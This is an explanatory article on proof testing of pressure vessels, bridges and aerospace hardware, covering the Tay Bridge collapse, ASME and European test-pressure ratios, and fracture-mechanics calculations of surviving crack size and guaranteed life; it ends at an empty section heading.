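# Proof testing and overload testing as demonstrations of margin

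## What a proof test is and what it claims to show

In a proof test, engineers load a real item beyond anything it should meet in service and expect it to come through undamaged. Makers, operators and inspectors run these tests on pressure vessels, pipelines, cranes, aircraft, spacecraft and bridges, usually before the item enters service and sometimes again during its life. AI developers now run similar tests, using more effort or stronger attackers than they expect a model to face in use. The engineering practice is much older and is easiest to explain with a steel vessel.

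Suppose a maker has rated a pressure vessel at 100 bar, about a hundred times atmospheric pressure. The owner fills it with water, raises the pressure to 130 bar, holds it there while inspectors look for leaks and bulges, and then releases it. Nothing leaks, and the vessel returns to its original dimensions.

The owner already had a calculated bursting pressure of, say, 220 bar, based on the wall thickness in the drawings, the steel strength on the mill's certificate and the assumption that the welds were sound. That figure describes the vessel as designed. It would still be 220 bar if a welder had left a gap on the inside of one seam, or if one plate had come from the wrong batch. The test put pressure on the actual seams and plates, so the owner now knows that whatever faults this vessel has, including faults nobody has thought of, they were not enough to make it fail at 130 bar on that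 day.

### Service load, resistance, margin and proof ratio

The service load is the largest load an item is expected to meet in normal use, here 100 bar. NASA's standard *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022) calls this the "limit load" and counts all expected operating conditions over the item's design life. The resistance is the load at which the item would fail, and usually nobody knows it exactly. The margin is the amount by which resistance exceeds service load. The proof ratio, which NASA calls the proof test factor, is the test load divided by the service load, here 130/100, or 1.3.

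S is the service load, R is the resistance and P is the test load. A pass shows that R was greater than P, even if the value of R is unknown. The margin, R − S, was therefore greater than P − S, which is 30 bar for this vessel.

A component can fail a proof test without bursting. *Significant Issues in Proof Testing*, a review written for NASA by Chell, McClung and colleagues (1994), counts any sign that a component is unfit for service as a failure, so a crack that lets fluid seep through the wall is a failure even if the crack is stable. Permanent stretching is also a failure, so the test load has a maximum as well as a minimum. NASA places the load above the limit load but below the yield strength, the point at which the metal starts to deform permanently.

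NASA also defines a "margin of safety", a similar phrase that can cause confusion. It is the allowable load divided by the product of the limit load and the required factor of safety, minus one. For the vessel above, with a calculated strength of 220 bar and a required factor of 2, it is 220/200 − 1, or 0.10. Engineers can calculate this before the vessel is built, so a bad weld does not change it.

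### Five kinds of load test

Load tests have different names in different industries, but they can be sorted by purpose into five kinds.

- A proof test is meant to show that a particular item has strength to spare. The load exceeds the service load, and the item goes into use afterwards.
- An acceptance test is a milder test of every unit to be used, meant to catch faults in manufacture. NASA applies it to hardware whose design has already qualified and sets the load at the limit load.
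- A qualification test is a severe test of a sample unit, meant to show that the design has margin. The sample is often a prototype that will never fly. (How severe the loads should be is a matter for the spacecraft standards.)
- A diagnostic test uses small, known loads. Engineers measure how far the structure bends or strains and correct their model of it. Most load tests on bridges are of this kind, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Primer on Bridge Load Testing* (2019), an American guide for practising engineers.
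- A test to destruction raises the load until the item breaks. It gives the resistance itself, for an item that no longer exists.

Bridge engineers can run the last kind only on structures already out of service. These tests still help the owners of other bridges, because they show how cautious the usual design assumptions are, as Lantsoght and Okumus (2018) note in *Evaluation of Concrete Bridge Behavior through Load Testing*.

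A diagnostic test and a proof test may both involve lorries on a bridge deck, but after a diagnostic test the engineer still has to calculate the bridge's strength. The test improves that calculation, which must extrapolate from small loads to large ones. Some of what holds a bridge up at small loads gives way at larger ones. For example, parapets and bearings that have rusted solid make a span stiffer than its designer intended. The Transportation Research Board advises engineers to remove such effects from the model before using it to rate the bridge. A proof test applies the large load itself, which removes much of the need to extrapolate.

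In practice the categories overlap and the terms vary, so a test's load and purpose are a safer guide than the name on its certificate. NASA defines a proof test as a way to find poor workmanship and material, which is also the purpose of an acceptance test; the proof test differs mainly in its higher load. A bridge crew that raises the load in small steps may begin with a diagnostic test and finish with a proof test, as de Vries (2026) describes in *Structural reliability updating through proof load testing*, a dissertation on concrete road bridges. For pressure equipment, EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, uses "proof pressure test" much more narrowly, only for cases where nobody has accurately calculated the required wall thickness or where the figure is in doubt. By that definition, the vessel in the example underwent an ordinary pressure test, because it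 came with a sound calculation.

### "It carried more, so it will carry less"

If an item passes a proof test, engineers infer that it can carry any smaller load. This inference is attractive because they can make it without a theory of why the item is strong. They can apply it to a bridge whose drawings are missing, or to one whose concrete has deteriorated in ways that nobody can model. The Transportation Research Board recommends proof tests for these cases. But the inference holds only if the later load is of the same kind as the test load, the item has not weakened since the test, and the test itself did no serious damage.

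Major-General Hutchinson inspected the new railway bridge over the Firth of Tay in Scotland for the Board of Trade over three days in February 1878. The official report, reproduced by The Victorian Web, records that he sent six locomotives across it coupled together. They weighed 438 tons in all and ran at up to 40 miles an hour while he watched for movement through a theodolite, according to the Open University. The bridge passed. On 28 December 1879 a violent storm struck it almost directly from the side, and the high central spans fell into the river with a passenger train inside them, killing everyone on board.

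Hutchinson's test, done in good weather, loaded the bridge downwards with the weight of locomotives. It did not test the bridge against sideways wind, for which the designer had made no explicit allowance, and adding a seventh locomotive would not have changed that. Hutchinson seems to have recognised this limitation, since he wrote that he would like to return and watch a train cross in a high wind.

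The mismatch between a proof test and service is often less obvious. Chell and colleagues point out that the test may differ from service in temperature, surroundings or type of load. Their example is a component that is most heavily stressed at start-up, when uneven heating strains the metal, but that the maker tests with internal pressure. The pressure may put little load on the spot that the heat stresses most. Some service loads are too difficult or expensive to reproduce, and they recommend other ways of finding flaws in the regions those loads affect.

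The second condition, that the item has not weakened, is also relevant to the Tay Bridge. Iron tie bars braced its piers, and in late 1877 people heard some of them chatter as trains went over. The noise stopped once workmen had tightened the joints. By October 1878, eight months after the test, the bridge's maintenance inspector was again finding loose ties, and he went on to pack about a hundred joints. Whatever part this played in the collapse, the bridge had changed somewhat between Hutchinson's test and the storm. Other items weaken for more ordinary reasons, as repeated loading lengthens cracks, corrosion thins walls, and hot metal slowly stretches. Support from outside the structure can also disappear, as when frozen ground braces a bridge during a winter test but is soft by May.

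The proof ratio is in part an allowance for decay. A vessel that has held 130 bar in a test and serves at 100 can lose 30 bar, or 23 per cent of the strength it demonstrated, and still carry its service load. If it had been tested only to 100 bar, even the smallest loss of strength could make it unsafe in service. How long the allowance lasts depends on how fast the item decays, so some owners repeat the test at intervals.

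A test can also damage the item, because an overload can make an existing crack grow without making it break through, leaving the item weaker than before. Chell and colleagues state that survival alone does not make a component fit for service, and that engineers have to weigh the damage from the test against what they learned from it. They cite a 1968 review by Nichols that reported several failures that investigators blamed on an earlier overload.

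The builder of a nineteenth-century American highway bridge tested its span of roughly 120 feet with a load of about 58,000 pounds, and the county commissioners accepted it. Less than ten years later, it fell under one team of horses and a little snow, which together weighed no more than half the test load. Traffic and weather may have weakened the bridge, or the test may have strained some part past recovery. Seeing the bridge stand through the test does not show which happened. The test load was also less than a quarter of what the builder had warranted the span to carry. With a proof ratio below 0.25, even a harmless test could not have shown any margin above the warranted load.

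### A lower bound, for one item

A pass gives only a lower bound on strength. A vessel that would burst at 135 bar and one that would burst at 300 bar would both pass a test at 130 bar with no leak or bulge, and both would get a signed certificate. The owner has no grounds for running either at 150 bar. A failure is far more informative because it fixes the resistance closely, but it can be destructive. Chell and colleagues mention a disc that broke up and caused massive damage while engineers at the Hinkley Point A power station were spinning it above its normal speed.

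Passing a proof test lowers the chance of a later failure but does not bring it to zero. Engineers can estimate the reduction only if they put numbers on what they believed before the test. If they were already sure that a vessel would hold 200 bar, they learn almost nothing from its survival at 130 bar. For bridges, where a load test costs far more than a calculation, Dutch researchers writing in the volume edited by Lantsoght and Okumus conclude that a test brings new information only when the uncertainty is large.

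The bound also applies only to the item tested. If one vessel in a batch of fifty holds 130 bar, another may still have a bad weld. NASA therefore requires a proof test of each flight unit where strength depends on workmanship. Testing all fifty vessels removes the weak ones, so the remaining group is more reliable than the original batch, although no individual vessel becomes stronger.

Engineers need independent grounds for thinking two items are alike before they can apply one's test result to the other. A qualification test depends entirely on such grounds. NASA's definition of a prototype, for example, requires the same drawings, materials, tooling, manufacturing processes and inspection methods as the flight hardware, and workers of the same level of competence. Likeness can also be a matter of degree. A 2020 German guideline discussed by de Vries lets engineers test only some of a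 set of similar concrete components if they raise the test load to cover the slight differences between them.

### From reassurance to calculation

For a long time, proof tests were largely a matter of custom. Before engineers had reliable models of how bridges carry load, they loaded a new bridge before or during its opening ceremony to show the public that it was safe. The Transportation Research Board lists three bridges that collapsed under test, over the Morava in Serbia, near Salez in Switzerland and at Maurin in France. By 1891, Swiss inspectors were placing the full design load on bridges and requiring that they remain standing and keep deflection or vibration within set limits. Load tests on bridges became less important as calculation improved in the twentieth century. France, Italy and Switzerland still require one before a major bridge opens, but de Vries notes that the loads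 are typically small and that these are really diagnostic tests. Interest has revived because many bridges from the post-war building boom have reached the end of their intended lives and their owners need to know whether to replace them.

The theory of proof testing came from work on pressure vessels. Until 1959, according to Chell and colleagues, engineers used proof tests to expose bad material and workmanship but could not quantify what a pass meant for later use. That year, engineers first applied fracture mechanics, the study of how cracks grow and when they begin to spread rapidly, to the result of a proof test. They could then calculate the largest crack a vessel might still contain after surviving a given pressure, and estimate how long that crack would take to grow to a dangerous size.

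## Setting the test pressure of a vessel

American makers of pressure vessels generally follow Section VIII of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code. Division 1 requires a water test at no less than 1.3 times the vessel's rated pressure. Division 2, an alternative set of rules that allows design by detailed stress analysis, requires 1.25 times. Boilers are covered by a separate section and must normally be tested at 1.5 times their rated pressure. These figures come from the 2021 edition, which Lower, Oland and Rose (2022) compared with the 2007 edition for the US pipeline regulator in *Equivalent Safety Evaluation of the 2021 Edition*.

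The European Union's Pressure Equipment Directive requires a test pressure of at least 1.43 times the maximum allowable pressure or 1.25 times the greatest loading the vessel may undergo in service, taking its temperature into account, whichever is larger. A vessel rated at 100 bar for use at room temperature would have to hold 130 or 125 bar in the United States, depending on the division, and 143 bar in Europe.

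Steel is weaker when hot, but makers usually run the test near room temperature. A vessel that works hot is therefore stronger during the test than in service, so 130 bar would not test it severely enough. ASME corrects for this by multiplying the test pressure by a stress ratio, which is the stress the code allows in the metal at the test temperature divided by the stress it allows at the design temperature. If those stresses are 150 and 120 megapascals (MPa), the ratio is 1.25 and the Division 1 test pressure rises from 130 to 162.5 bar. For a vessel that combines several materials, the maker uses the lowest of their ratios. This avoids overloading the metal that loses the least strength when hot, but it tests the other metals somewhat less severely than their own ratios would require.

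Division 2 also limits the test pressure. In a water test, the average stress through the wall may not exceed 95 per cent of the yield strength. Division 1 sets no such figure, but an inspector may reject a vessel that the test has visibly distorted.

The minimum test pressure can conflict with the ceiling on stress during the test. In 2007 ASME brought Division 2 into line with European practice and raised the minimum factor to 1.43. A vessel designed to the full allowable stress may work at two-thirds of yield, so the test would take it to 95.3 per cent of yield, just over the ceiling. Makers then had to hit almost exactly one pressure or thicken the wall just to pass the test. ASME returned to 1.25 in 2019. CLAP's *Form N° 57* (2007), a French guidance sheet on the same rule in an earlier version of the directive, left the choice of pressure to case-by-case judgement but required that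 it not become "design-relevant".

The ratios have little theory behind them. The tests are mainly meant to find leaks and expose gross errors in design, material or welding. Lower and colleagues state that they are not meant to verify a vessel's bursting strength, and cite the differences between codes, editions and test fluids as support. Still, the Division 1 ratio of 1.3 is useful in relation to service. If a fire heats a vessel, its relief devices must stop the pressure from rising more than 21 per cent above the rating, so a vessel that has held 1.3 times its rating should never meet a higher pressure in service.

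That assurance is missing when the maker uses gas, because the Division 1 minimum is only 1.1 (1.15 in Division 2). The minimum is lower because testing with gas is dangerous. Water barely compresses, so it stores little energy and the pressure drops as soon as the vessel breaks open. A cubic metre of water at 130 bar stores roughly 40 kilojoules. The same volume of air stores about 25 megajoules, some 600 times as much, and a rupture releases it at once. Division 1 allows gas for vessels whose supports cannot safely carry the weight of water, and for vessels that are hard to dry and whose contents cannot tolerate traces of water. In Europe, makers who replace the water test must first carry out extra checks, such as non-destructive inspection.

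### Why cracks govern

None of these ratios tells an owner how large a flaw could have survived the test. For that, engineers need fracture mechanics.

A sound steel wall shares its load evenly. A crack cannot carry tension across its faces, so the load that would have passed through it crowds around its tip, and the metal there may tear at a pressure that the rest of the wall carries easily. A deeper crack diverts more load. Engineers measure the severity at the tip with the stress intensity, K:

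K = Yσ√(πa)

Here σ is the stress in the wall, a is the depth of the crack, and Y is a number that depends on the crack's shape and position. For a semicircular crack in the surface of a plate, Y is about 0.7. K is a stress multiplied by the square root of a length, so its unit is MPa√m.

Each metal has a limiting value of K, its fracture toughness, which laboratories measure by pulling apart specimens that already contain a crack. In a brittle metal the crack runs as soon as K reaches the toughness. Setting K equal to the toughness, Kc, and solving for the depth gives the critical crack, the deepest one the wall can carry at that stress:

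a = (1/π) × (Kc/Yσ)²

Stress appears here as a square, so doubling the stress cuts the critical crack to a quarter of its depth. This is what makes an overload informative. Write α for the proof ratio. The stress in the wall rises in proportion to the pressure, so it is σ in service and ασ in the test. The deepest crack that could survive the test, aₚ, and the critical crack in service, aₛ, are then

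aₚ = (1/π) × (Kc/Yασ)² and aₛ = (1/π) × (Kc/Yσ)²

and dividing one by the other leaves

aₛ = α²aₚ

A vessel that has passed a test at 1.5 times its service pressure cannot contain a crack deeper than aₚ, and any crack it contains must grow to at least 2.25aₚ before it can break the vessel in service. The factor of 2.25 does not depend on the toughness, the service stress or the shape factor, provided the toughness and shape factor are the same in the test and in service.

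This reasoning is the quantitative method of 1959, which C. F. Tiffany and J. N. Masters published some years later with other applications of fracture mechanics to pressure vessels. Tiffany went on to develop it for aerospace hardware such as high-pressure gas bottles, solid-fuel motor cases and tanks for very cold liquid propellants. According to Chell and colleagues, he also preferred to describe a test by comparing stress intensity with toughness. They agree that this comparison, not the ratio of test pressure to service pressure, ultimately determines the remaining safe life. For example, if a crack barely survives a test at 1.5 times service pressure, its stress intensity is two-thirds of the metal's toughness when the vessel returns to service pressure.

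### A worked example

We consider a vessel of high-strength steel with a toughness of 40 MPa√m and a wall stress of 400 MPa in service. We assume that it may contain a half-circular surface crack, so Y is 0.7, and that the steel does not yield during the test.

In service, Yσ is 280 MPa, so the critical crack depth is (1/π) × (40/280)² = 0.0065 m, or 6.5 mm. A test at a proof ratio of 1.5 raises the stress to 600 MPa, and the deepest crack that could survive it is 6.5/1.5², or 2.9 mm. A test at a ratio of 1.25 could leave cracks up to 4.2 mm deep.

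The method is to assume the worst case that the test result allows, a crack 2.9 mm deep in the vessel wall, and calculate how long it would take to become dangerous. Nobody has found such a crack in this vessel, and there may be none.

Each time the owner pressurises and empties the vessel, the crack grows a little. Engineers often describe this growth, called fatigue, with a power law:

growth per cycle = C × (ΔK)ᵐ

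where ΔK is the change in stress intensity over the cycle. Suppose that C is 1 × 10⁻¹¹ (for growth in metres and K in MPa√m), that m is 3, and that the pressure goes from zero to full and back each time, so that ΔK is simply K at the service pressure. As the crack deepens K rises, and growth speeds up. Adding up the cycles from aₚ to aₛ gives

N = 2/[C(Yσ√π)³] × (1/√aₚ − 1/√aₛ)

With these numbers, N is about 10,150 cycles after a 1.5 test and about 5,080 after a 1.25 test. The 1.5 test demonstrates twice the life because a crack takes as many cycles to grow from 2.9 to 4.2 mm as it then takes to grow from 4.2 to 6.5 mm.

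For a growth exponent of 3, the equation gives a guaranteed life proportional to α − 1, the amount by which the proof ratio exceeds one. A test at exactly the service pressure therefore guarantees no life. The table applies the calculation to this one vessel at the minimum ratios in the codes.

| Proof ratio | A test with this minimum ratio | Deepest surviving crack | Guaranteed life | Life divided by 4 |
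|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ASME Division 1, gas | 5.4 mm | 2,030 cycles | 510 cycles |
| 1.25 | ASME Division 2, water | 4.2 mm | 5,080 cycles | 1,270 cycles |
| 1.3 | ASME Division 1, water | 3.8 mm | 6,090 cycles | 1,520 cycles |
| 1.43 | European directive, water | 3.2 mm | 8,730 cycles | 2,180 cycles |
| 1.5 | ASME boilers, water | 2.9 mm | 10,150 cycles | 2,540 cycles |

Too high a test pressure can destroy a usable vessel. By calculation, the 1.1 test is enough for an owner who needs only 2,000 cycles. Testing the same vessel at 1.5 would destroy it if it had a 4 mm crack, although that crack would have done no harm in 2,000 cycles. Chell and colleagues give 1.1 to 1.5 as the typical range of proof ratios and describe the choice as a balance between failures on the test stand and failures in service.

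### The interval to the next test

The last column of the table is there because nobody should run a vessel to the end of its calculated life. Growth rates scatter, and real pressure cycles are rarely as regular as those in a calculation. Owners who use repeated proof tests to recertify equipment usually require the calculated remaining life to be some multiple of the time to the next test. In aerospace, according to Chell and colleagues, that multiple can be as high as 4 for components whose fracture would be critical. With a multiple of 4, the example vessel would need another test after about 2,540 cycles, or seven years at one cycle a day.

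A second pass resets the calculation. Whatever has happened to the vessel in the meantime, it again contains no crack deeper than 2.9 mm, and the next interval can be as long as the last, as long as the toughness and the service conditions have not changed. (Operators of old gas pipelines sometimes add a brief spike to a higher pressure, which rules out smaller cracks and so lengthens the interval.)

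The calculation can also start from the interval the owner wants between proof tests and find the test pressure that will justify it. AFGROW's *Handbook for Damage Tolerant Design*, an engineering guide to structures that must tolerate cracks, gives the example of a steel vessel with a wall 0.4 inches (10 mm) thick. The vessel operates at 2,000 pounds per square inch and goes through five pressure cycles a day, and its only inspection is a yearly proof test.

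The end point in this case is a crack that has grown through the whole wall. As the crack reaches that depth, its stress intensity is 80 in the handbook's units, below the steel's toughness of 90. Once it breaks through, it becomes a slot open on both sides, and its stress intensity jumps to about 112. This exceeds the toughness, so the vessel would burst rather than leak.

Working back from there, the handbook adds together two kinds of crack growth. Fatigue acts throughout. Stress-corrosion cracking, in which chemical attack extends a crack under steady load, begins only when the stress intensity passes a threshold of 65. A crack 0.245 inches deep would take one year to grow through the wall, and a crack 0.20 inches deep would take two. The handbook requires a factor of two on life, so the test has to rule out cracks deeper than 0.20 inches. This requires a proof ratio of about 1.6, with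 the wall stressed to 80 per cent of its yield strength. Without the factor of two, a ratio of about 1.44 would be enough.

### Why high toughness is the safe assumption

Engineers who are unsure of a material's properties normally assume the least favorable values. If samples of a steel range in toughness from 40 to 50 MPa√m, they calculate with 40. This is correct for calculating the critical crack size in service, because a smaller crack can break a vessel of lower toughness.

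For the proof test, the same habit errs on the dangerous side. Assuming a lower toughness during the test also implies that only small cracks could have survived, when larger ones may have survived too. Suppose the crack was in steel with a toughness of 50 during the test. At 600 MPa, the deepest crack that could survive is then 4.5 mm instead of 2.9 mm. If it later grows into steel with a toughness of 40, it still becomes critical at 6.5 mm, and the guaranteed life falls from 10,150 cycles to about 4,060.

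The effective proof ratio is the test's proof ratio multiplied by the service toughness and divided by the test toughness. For the 1.5 test, it is 1.5 × 40/50, or only 1.2. For a 1.25 test, it would be exactly 1.0, which would guarantee no margin even though the vessel had held 25 per cent more than its service pressure. A seemingly modest uncertainty in the steel's toughness can therefore eliminate an ordinary test margin.

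Such a difference can arise in several ways. A weld, the metal beside it heated by the welding, and the original plate can all have different toughnesses, and a crack may start in one and grow into another. The tip of the flaw can also change. Many natural flaws are blunt and resist fracture as though the metal were tougher, but fatigue in service may sharpen them. Chell and colleagues warn that the apparent toughness could then drop substantially, possibly causing catastrophic failure in a vessel that had passed its test.

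Chell and colleagues therefore recommend using the highest plausible toughness and yield strength to work out which flaws could have survived the test, and the lowest plausible values to work out which flaws are critical in service. The highest plausible toughness is hard to establish, because standard tests are designed to give values that are safe for ordinary design and so tend to err low. Chell and colleagues knew of no guidelines for measuring an upper bound.

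The recommendation can also erase most of the benefit of an effective test, and analysts often use one set of values for both calculations instead. Chell and colleagues accept this if the analyst can show that the material does not vary much along the path the crack would take. That condition seems fair, but meeting it requires detailed knowledge of the metal, and owners often turn to a proof test because they lack such knowledge. Chell and colleagues prefer instead to treat toughness and crack size as probability distributions, though they found few data on how either varies.

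Higher toughness can shorten the guaranteed life even when it is uniform. If the example vessel had a toughness of 50 throughout, the critical crack size in service would rise to 10.1 mm, but the guaranteed life would fall to about 8,120 cycles. This is because larger cracks could have survived the test, and larger cracks grow faster. The tougher vessel is no less safe, since it would last longer than the original with any given crack, but its owner learns less from the test about which cracks it has.

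### Crack shape

The example assumed a half-circular crack. Cracks in real vessels may be long and shallow, and these are worse for a given depth because there is less sound metal at the ends to share the load. Chell and colleagues give typical ratios of depth to half-length between 0.1 and 1, where 1 is a half-circle.

With Y at 1.1, roughly right for a very long crack, the 1.5 test rules out cracks deeper than 1.2 mm. This limit is shallower than 2.9 mm, but it does not mean a longer life, because the critical depth in service also shrinks, to 2.6 mm. A long crack just shallow enough to pass the test would reach that depth in only about 4,110 cycles.

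Unless engineers know what crack shapes to expect, they have to repeat the calculation for a range of shapes. For each crack length, they find the greatest depth that could have survived the test. They then calculate how each of these cracks would grow under service loads, allowing for changes in shape, and take the shortest life as the life of the vessel.

The shape factor can also vary with crack size, which makes the square rule only approximate. In another of AFGROW's examples, a crack runs out from the edge of a hole, where the stress is highest. A proof ratio of 1.23 rules out cracks longer than 0.05 inches. For a ratio of 1.5, the square rule predicts a limit of about 0.034 inches, but the handbook's equation gives 0.0245 inches. The limit is lower than the rule predicts because shorter cracks lie wholly within the most highly stressed metal by the hole.

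All of these calculations treat the metal as elastic up to the crack tip. In reality a small region there yields, which makes the crack more dangerous than the simple formula indicates. This error is harmless for the test, because the largest surviving crack is smaller than calculated. But the formula also overestimates the size of the critical crack in service, which is unsafe. Chell and colleagues consider it essential to include yielding in any analysis of a ductile metal. The calculation above also leaves out any tearing of the crack during the test.

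### Testing in the cold

Lower toughness during the test strengthens the guarantee, because smaller cracks then break the vessel. Many steels become more brittle as they cool, so a vessel can be tested cold, and if it survives it will be tougher in warmer service. If cooling lowered the toughness of the example vessel from 40 to 35 during a 1.5 test, the largest surviving crack would shrink from 2.9 to 2.2 mm and the guaranteed life would rise to about 14,500 cycles.

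Engineers can instead use the benefit to lower the test load. For the crack beside the hole, according to AFGROW, ruling out a 0.05-inch crack takes a proof ratio of 1.23 at room temperature but only 1.08 at −40°F (−40°C). These ratios imply that the cold reduces toughness by only about an eighth, yet this cuts the overload by almost two-thirds. This is the idea behind the cold proof test of the F-111 combat aircraft.

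By contrast, ASME's rules for ordinary vessels require the metal in a Division 1 gas test to be at least 17°C above the lowest temperature for which the vessel was designed, to reduce the risk of brittle fracture. The stress ratio in the codes is no substitute for a cold test, since it allows for strength that the metal loses at high temperature and does not account for toughness.

The two approaches suit different purposes. A maker who wants to confirm that a vessel is sound, with workers standing nearby, has good reason to avoid a sudden break. An operator who needs to know the largest crack left in an expensive structure may accept the risk of a break on the test stand. Cold tests are sometimes not worthwhile even then, because they cost more, more hardware fails them, and they can start cracks that would not have formed at the working temperature.

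### When inspection does better

A proof test puts an upper limit on crack size. Direct inspection with ultrasound, X-rays, magnetic particles or penetrating dye can also set this limit, and the life calculation is the same either way. If ultrasound could reliably find every crack deeper than 2 mm in the example vessel, the guaranteed life would be about 16,300 cycles, compared with 10,150 from the proof test at a ratio of 1.5. A proof test would need a ratio of 1.8 to guarantee the longer life, and the resulting wall stress of 720 MPa might well exceed the steel's yield strength.

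Inspection is most likely to be better than a proof test when the metal is tough. With a toughness of 120 MPa√m instead of 40, every crack size in the example is nine times as large, and the simple formula gives 26 mm for the deepest crack that could survive a 1.5 test. Many vessel walls are thinner than that. In tough metals, a vessel usually fails when the uncracked part of the wall can no longer carry the load, and by then the crack extends through much of the thickness. Cracks nearly as deep as the critical one can pass the test. Chell and colleagues think that fairly simple and cheap inspection may well be the better safeguard for such metals. The same applies to thin walls, even in less tough metals.

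Proof tests therefore work best on brittle materials, which are also the most likely to fracture in service. If a tough steel vessel passes, that is still good evidence against leaks, incorrect plate and missing welds, the gross errors that the codes target. It is only weak evidence against cracks of a few millimetres.

The ultrasound example depends on the inspection being reliable, however. An inspector can miss a crack or misjudge its depth, and some parts of a vessel are too awkward in shape for a probe to reach. Pressure loads the whole vessel at once, so nobody needs to know where to look. For this reason Chell and colleagues accept cost, difficulty or possible damage as grounds for dropping a proof test only if a reliable inspection can take its place. If inspection cannot find cracks as small as those the test screens out, and the life after the test is still too short, the remaining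 choices are a higher proof ratio or very frequent retests.

Most owners of critical equipment use both proof testing and crack inspection, and the order matters because an overload can leave the faces of a tight crack slightly apart, making the crack easier to detect. After a series of proof tests in 1969 on engine combustor cases for the C-5 transport aircraft, inspectors using ordinary penetrating dye found previously undetectable cracks in six cases.

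## Running a pressure test and limiting the damage it does

The overload that opened the cracks in the C-5 combustor cases may also have lengthened some of them. Engineers can't remove this risk, but they can reduce it by how they run the test. The right conditions depend on the purpose of the test. According to Chell and colleagues, engineers generally agree that a test meant to show that a component can survive in service should reproduce the service temperature and surroundings. If the purpose is to rule out large cracks, engineers should avoid anything that complicates the calculation, such as a corrosive fluid or a temperature at which nobody has measured the metal's properties.

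### Temperature and fluid

Owners who test at too low a temperature find out quickly, because the hardware breaks or develops new cracks. Too high a temperature is harder to notice, because the metal is tougher when warm and hardware with larger cracks can pass the test.

For steels that turn brittle in the cold, a warm test also increases the load a cracked vessel can later carry in the cold before the crack runs. The warm metal at the crack tip stretches instead of splitting, which blunts the tip and leaves the metal around it in compression once the load comes off. Engineers call this warm prestressing. Bell (1997), in a summary for the British welding institute TWI, notes that the ordinary water test has this effect on vessels designed to work below ambient temperature.

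A warm test therefore reveals less about the cracks in such a vessel but makes them less dangerous. Chell and colleagues still think it reasonable to leave this benefit out of the calculation, because a small amount of crack growth in service can remove it. Warmth can also harm the metal. Some steels lose ductility if they are strained and then aged at a raised temperature, and metal hot enough to creep keeps stretching while the crew holds the load.

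A ductile vessel full of water usually leaks before it breaks, so engineers can examine the crack and work out what caused it. A burst under gas can destroy both the vessel and the evidence. In November 2025 SpaceX was pressurising Booster 18 with gas when its liquid-oxygen tank ruptured, leaving what NASASpaceflight (2025) called a massive hole. Booster 18 was the first stage of a new version of the Starship rocket, and SpaceX had no other booster of that version to test.

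Some rocket parts must hold high-pressure hydrogen, which makes many metals brittle. Testing a part with hydrogen shows directly whether it can hold the gas, but the metal also absorbs some of the hydrogen and may be brittle afterwards. Chell and colleagues advise choosing a pressure, temperature and duration that keep the amount absorbed small.

### Loading, holding and unloading

The main European, American and Japanese codes require crews to raise the pressure gradually and hold it for 10 to 30 minutes, according to Baylac and Boucher's survey in *Beneficial Effects of Higher Pressure Testing on Redistribution of Residual Stresses* (2003). Gradual loading lets the crew control the pressure and gives them time to notice trouble. Very fast loading can change the strength and toughness of some metals, so that the vessel resists the test differently than it will resist service loads. Chell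 and colleagues suspect that crews rarely pressurise aerospace parts fast enough for this to matter.

The hold has to last long enough for the pressure to settle and for inspectors to look for leaks. Most of a half-hour hold seems to be for the inspection. Cracks can grow under a steady load, but some investigators cited by Chell and colleagues found that parts that failed during the hold always did so within the first minute or so, and that much longer holds had no significant effect. In other experiments, crack growth gradually slowed during the hold, except in parts close to failure, where it sometimes slowed and then sped up until the part broke. There may therefore be no hold time after which a crew can be sure that a part will survive.

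Unloading needs care because, as Tiffany warned, a crack can keep growing as the pressure falls and pass unnoticed. At full pressure, a crack that grows too deep breaks the part and removes it from use. At lower pressure, the part can tolerate a deeper crack, so the crack can grow without breaking the part.

Suppose the high-strength steel vessel in the worked example undergoes its 1.5 test in a fluid that attacks the steel. At full test pressure, a crack deeper than 2.9 mm would break the vessel. Once the pressure has fallen to 1.2 times the service pressure, a crack would have to be deeper than 4.5 mm to break it. A vessel whose crack grew to that depth as the pressure fell would have about 4,060 cycles left, while the owner would be counting on 10,150. Chell and colleagues therefore suggest raising and lowering the load as quickly as possible, especially lowering it.

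### One cycle or several

Tiffany also argued that engineers gain nothing by applying the test load more than once, because each extra cycle can lengthen the cracks. Engineers generally accept this for brittle metals. Rocketdyne, the division of Rockwell International that built the Space Shuttle's main engines, concluded the opposite for ductile metals.

Engineers took up repeated loading after some components that had passed one proof test failed a second. In later tests, components failed on the second, third, fourth or fifth cycle, at pressures significantly below the one they had held on the first. Pipeline operators call this a pressure reversal. The failures generally began at undetected flaws, typically in thin sections where the flaw took up much of the wall. In several cases, engineers judged that the component would have posed a significant risk of failure or malfunction in service.

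These cases show that a badly flawed part can pass a single test cycle and stay in use. They are weaker evidence that five cycles are better than one, because the early cycles may have worsened some of the flaws. Rocketdyne's engines performed well after repeated loading, but that alone does not show how they would have performed after a single cycle.

The argument for repeated loading is that it can make a group of parts safer, even though it damages some of them. Suppose that 1,000 parts survive the first cycle and that 10 of them have cracks that would cause a failure in service. Four more cycles break eight of the ten, but they also lengthen cracks in the other parts, and three that would have been fine become dangerous. The group then has five dangerous parts instead of ten.

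Whether real parts behave like this depends on how many cracks of each size they had at the start. The worst-case method of the previous section cannot show any benefit from extra cycles, because it assumes that the surviving crack is about to break the part after any number of cycles. Chell and colleagues concluded in 1994 that the basic idea of multiple-cycle testing appeared sound, but that nobody had yet produced a rigorous theory of it. Three of the five authors worked for Rockwell, so they had an interest in the result. They did reject the argument that extra cycles allow a lower test pressure, because a lower pressure lets larger cracks through.

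### Inspection before, during and after

Inspectors who examine a part before and after the test can see which cracks have grown. If they skip the second inspection, the part can be certified and enter service with a crack that grew undetected during the test. Even a modest overload opens tight cracks, so Chell and colleagues suggest lowering the load to reduce the risk of damage when the main reason for the test is better inspection.

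Since about 1965, engineers have also monitored proof tests with sensors on the surface. The sensors detect the small bursts of elastic energy that a crack gives off when it grows or when its faces rub together. With several sensors, engineers can locate the source from the differences in arrival time. A rising rate of bursts is a likely sign that a crack is close to failure, and the crew can stop the test when they see it.

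Acoustic emission testing monitors a whole component for cracks with a few sensors, and inspectors don't have to know in advance where a crack is. But the sensors also pick up yielding metal and background noise, and they cannot measure a crack's size, depth or direction, so inspectors often have to check the spot with another method, such as ultrasound.

### Why tough metals make poor subjects

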